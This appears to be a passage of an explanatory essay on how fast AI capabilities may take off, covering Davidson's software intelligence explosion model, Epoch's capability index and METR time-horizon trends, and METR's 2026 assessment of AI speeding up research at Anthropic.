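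AI research also needs compute for experiments, and adding AI researchers would not provide it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the effective input to research. With a fixed number of chips, only the other third could grow, so the effective returns would fall to about a third of their value, which is below 1. Davidson had allowed for this bottleneck but thought software progress would more likely than not keep accelerating anyway. Even if it did not, he expected superintelligence within a year of developing AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

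Nobody outside the leading developers can settle this yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how to calculate research input from growth in spending on researchers, experiments and running AI, but companies have not published enough detail about their experiments for outsiders to do the calculation.

Davidson later pursued the question at Forethought, a research organization. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth argue that progress would speed up as soon as AI could do all AI research, because existing chips could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend mainly on r.

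A second paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates that software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching its limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this gain equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. If that progress happened within a few months, it would look like a discontinuity on a yearly chart, even if each step followed smoothly from the last.

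Estimates of r may also be too high because some new algorithms save little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones. Part of their measured benefit therefore comes from larger runs, which a fixed stock of chips would not allow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small, because he believes companies remeasure their progress every few months. In his hypothetical example, correcting for a threefold increase in compute reduces the gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times.

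### Algorithms have improved faster than Davidson assumed

Davidson assumed that the efficiency of software for training AI was doubling every 2.5 years. He chose a cautious figure, since most measurements in specific fields gave doubling times of one to two years. He said faster progress would shorten takeoff.

The later estimates are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale of capability. They measured how much capability rises with compute alone in three families of Llama models, and attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better algorithms. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year, so efficiency doubles in under five months. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year depending on the model family. Patel and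 Han's smaller experiments imply a doubling about every 13 months if the gains from data and design multiply, which is still more than twice as fast as Davidson assumed.

Evidence from inside Anthropic also supports this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish adds that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

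Faster software progress shortens the predicted takeoff. If software improved sixfold a year, effective compute in Davidson's simple model would grow by about one order of magnitude a year instead of 0.4, even after the share of chips stopped rising. The eight-year estimate would fall to about three years, before counting any help from AIs doing research.

That calculation keeps the gap at four orders of magnitude, which may be too small. If effective compute has grown much faster than Davidson thought, each order of magnitude has added less capability than he supposed, and the remaining gap could be larger. Rapid progress also does not show that r is above 1, because sixfold annual growth in efficiency implies that only if research input has been growing less than sixfold a year.

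## Measured trends in AI capability since 2023

Davidson's model assumes smooth progress. Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, have published measurements that help check this assumption. Epoch combines many benchmarks, or standardized tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimates how long a task each model can complete.

### Two scales of capability

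Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them. To compare models over longer periods, the ECI uses the method from Ho and colleagues' Rosetta Stone paper. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

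A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no informative test in common, but Epoch can compare them through models released in between.

The units are partly a matter of choice. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and other numbers would only stretch or shift the scale. The formula relating ability to expected score matters more. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability raises the expected score from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, then to 95%, so all three gains count as equal progress. A different formula could rank the models in the same order but space them differently, which could turn a straight trend into a curve. But no smooth change of formula can create or remove a sudden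 jump, so these scales are better evidence about jumps than about acceleration.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers usually plot their logarithm. The blogger foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, puts the doubling time at about seven months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizons shorter, but they still grow exponentially.

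### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The researchers compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the early results, used it to predict later ones, then added a data point and repeated the test, because a flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

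Progress sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started above the line for other models and improved two to three times as fast.

Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well on individual measures, so it is clearer that AI progress sped up than how it did. Progress may have switched once to a faster steady pace, or it may have been accelerating all along.

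The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain, because several things changed within a few months. Companies let models use more computation per answer, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The date is approximate too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. *METR Time Horizons* later estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but warned that the faster pace may be temporary because companies cannot keep buying chips at an increasing rate for many more years.

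WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change. But the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can easily check answers. Progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up as much.

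In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. A straight line fitted the scores of all 13 record-setting reasoning models well, up to the latest one in June 2026.

### How large the jump was

AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and the same method can be applied to Epoch's data. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, Epoch's line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for other models was at about 132.6. At the earlier rate of about 6.4 points a year, that gap equals 0.7 years of progress.

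This probably understates the surprise, because the older line includes models that came out after o1-mini. A forecaster in September 2024 would have had only the record-setting models from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores rose by 3 points a year between those two, and at that rate o1-mini was about two years early. Based on a line through all five record-setters from that period, it was about three years early.

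All of these estimates are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At 3 points a year, a ten-year jump would have put o1-mini at about 161, which no public model reached until April 2026. But the trend before o1-mini was only 18 months old, and a two-year jump is large in such a young field.

Progress can be uneven from one release to the next. GPT-4 scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5, which was a year older. No model scored higher than GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, whose 0.3-point lead was well within the margin of error. Christiano expects competition to keep leads in valuable technology small, but rivals took almost a year to catch up with GPT-4, a very valuable product. The straight trend lines in Epoch's charts average over jumps and pauses of this size.

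### Three Claude models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points more on Anthropic's version of the ECI than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic calculated that progress since Opus 4.6 had been 4.3 times as fast as before. Analysts read this as more than eight months of progress in two, which would put Mythos Preview about half a year ahead of the earlier trend. The result depends heavily on the starting point, since Anthropic found that progress was only 1.9 times as fast when measured from Opus 4.5, released a few months before Opus 4.6.

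Mythos Preview was not a clear sign of AI speeding up its own development, because Anthropic credited the model's gains to human research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, treats it as a single data point that may reflect an unusually large increase in compute. METR could not settle the matter either, because its estimate of the model's time horizon, 16 hours or more, had a very wide interval.

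In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 on the ECI. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was at 162.0 that day, so the best public model was almost exactly on it. Opus 4.6 had been about 2 points below the line, so Anthropic's leap in the spring was partly catching up with OpenAI.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's September trend line, extended to that date, gave about 168. The six-point gap equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year and puts the model at the very top of the range Epoch considered likely. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but "just one data point". Epoch had also changed its scoring method in the meantime, though this moved strong models' scores by only about a point on average.

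### Capabilities are getting harder to measure

A version of Yudkowsky's objection to smooth curves can be raised against the ECI, because averaging many tests can hide abrupt changes in particular skills. Skills do improve at different speeds. When GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

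METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. By early 2026 these models had time horizons of about 12 hours, which foxphilip explains is close to the most that METR's tasks can measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Progress could look explosive on those tasks while horizons for other work rise slowly.

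High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Christiano's prediction concerns economic output, which neither scale measures.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Public benchmarks also miss models that companies have not released. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They took no payment, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence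 METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

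METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more when the speed-up began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still could not make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Outsiders can't easily assess the 80% estimate because it rests largely on redacted evidence.

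Epoch tracks the best public model from any developer, while METR's main estimate covers one company, which may explain why METR's finding seems to conflict with Epoch's linear trend. Epoch's scores allow a rough comparison.

| Best released model | February 2024 to about October 2025 | About October 2025 to June 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic | 13 points a year | 22 points a year | 1.7 times |
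| From any developer | 15 points a year | 18 points a year | 1.2 times |

Anthropic held the record at the start of this period with Claude 3 Opus and at the end with Fable 5. It fell behind in between, so part of its later speed was catching up. METR listed an unusually slow earlier rate as one reason its estimate could be too high. The smaller speed-up across all developers is hard to distinguish from a straight line with so few data points.

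METR also saw results from unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that results from public models could be explained by a one-time jump at Mythos, with no other change in the pace of progress, but that the unreleased models' results rule this out. If so, Epoch's public trend should steepen as companies release these models, and Fable 5.2's score fits this prediction.

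### From a doubling to superintelligence

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if training compute is not growing any faster, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

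Cotra assumes researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Under this assumption, making discoveries two to three times as fast without extra compute takes four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find, so AI's help must keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She concludes that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

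Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if better AI keeps making researchers faster and they keep producing better AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also changed their forecasts after METR's report. They now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

Cotra's tenfold figure is much less certain than METR's doubling. Kwa (2026), also at METR, used the eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate is a lower bound and assumes the code is as good as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

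Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more compute for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. In Cotra's formula, doubling the usual compute for experiments would halve the extra work needed, from a range of 4 to 9 times to a range of 2 to 4.5 times. The feedback from AI would then be weaker, and Anthropic would have to keep buying more chips to sustain the pace.

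Tadepalli also points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, not the step from there to superintelligence. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still lack the data to match experts in other fields. METR's findings would not change the mind of someone who already expected that obstacle.

Even within AI research, a doubling does not show that progress will keep accelerating. It could be a one-time change to a faster steady pace, as the 2024 speed-up may have been. Davidson (2026) distinguishes these possibilities in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. An explosion still depends on whether the feedback is strong enough to keep speeding up progress with a fixed amount of compute.

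### What each side can claim

No model has been anywhere near ten years ahead of its trend, which fits Christiano's view. AI also seems to have started speeding up AI research before it could do the most important parts alone, as he predicted.

Yudkowsky can answer that the trend was a poor guide even without a jump of that size. If the old trend for non-reasoning models had continued, the best score in November 2026 would have been about 146. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which the old trend would have taken more than four additional years to reach. Most of that lead came from faster progress after 2024, not from the initial jump. METR's findings also support his argument that a rate of progress set by human researchers cannot predict what happens once AI does much of the research.
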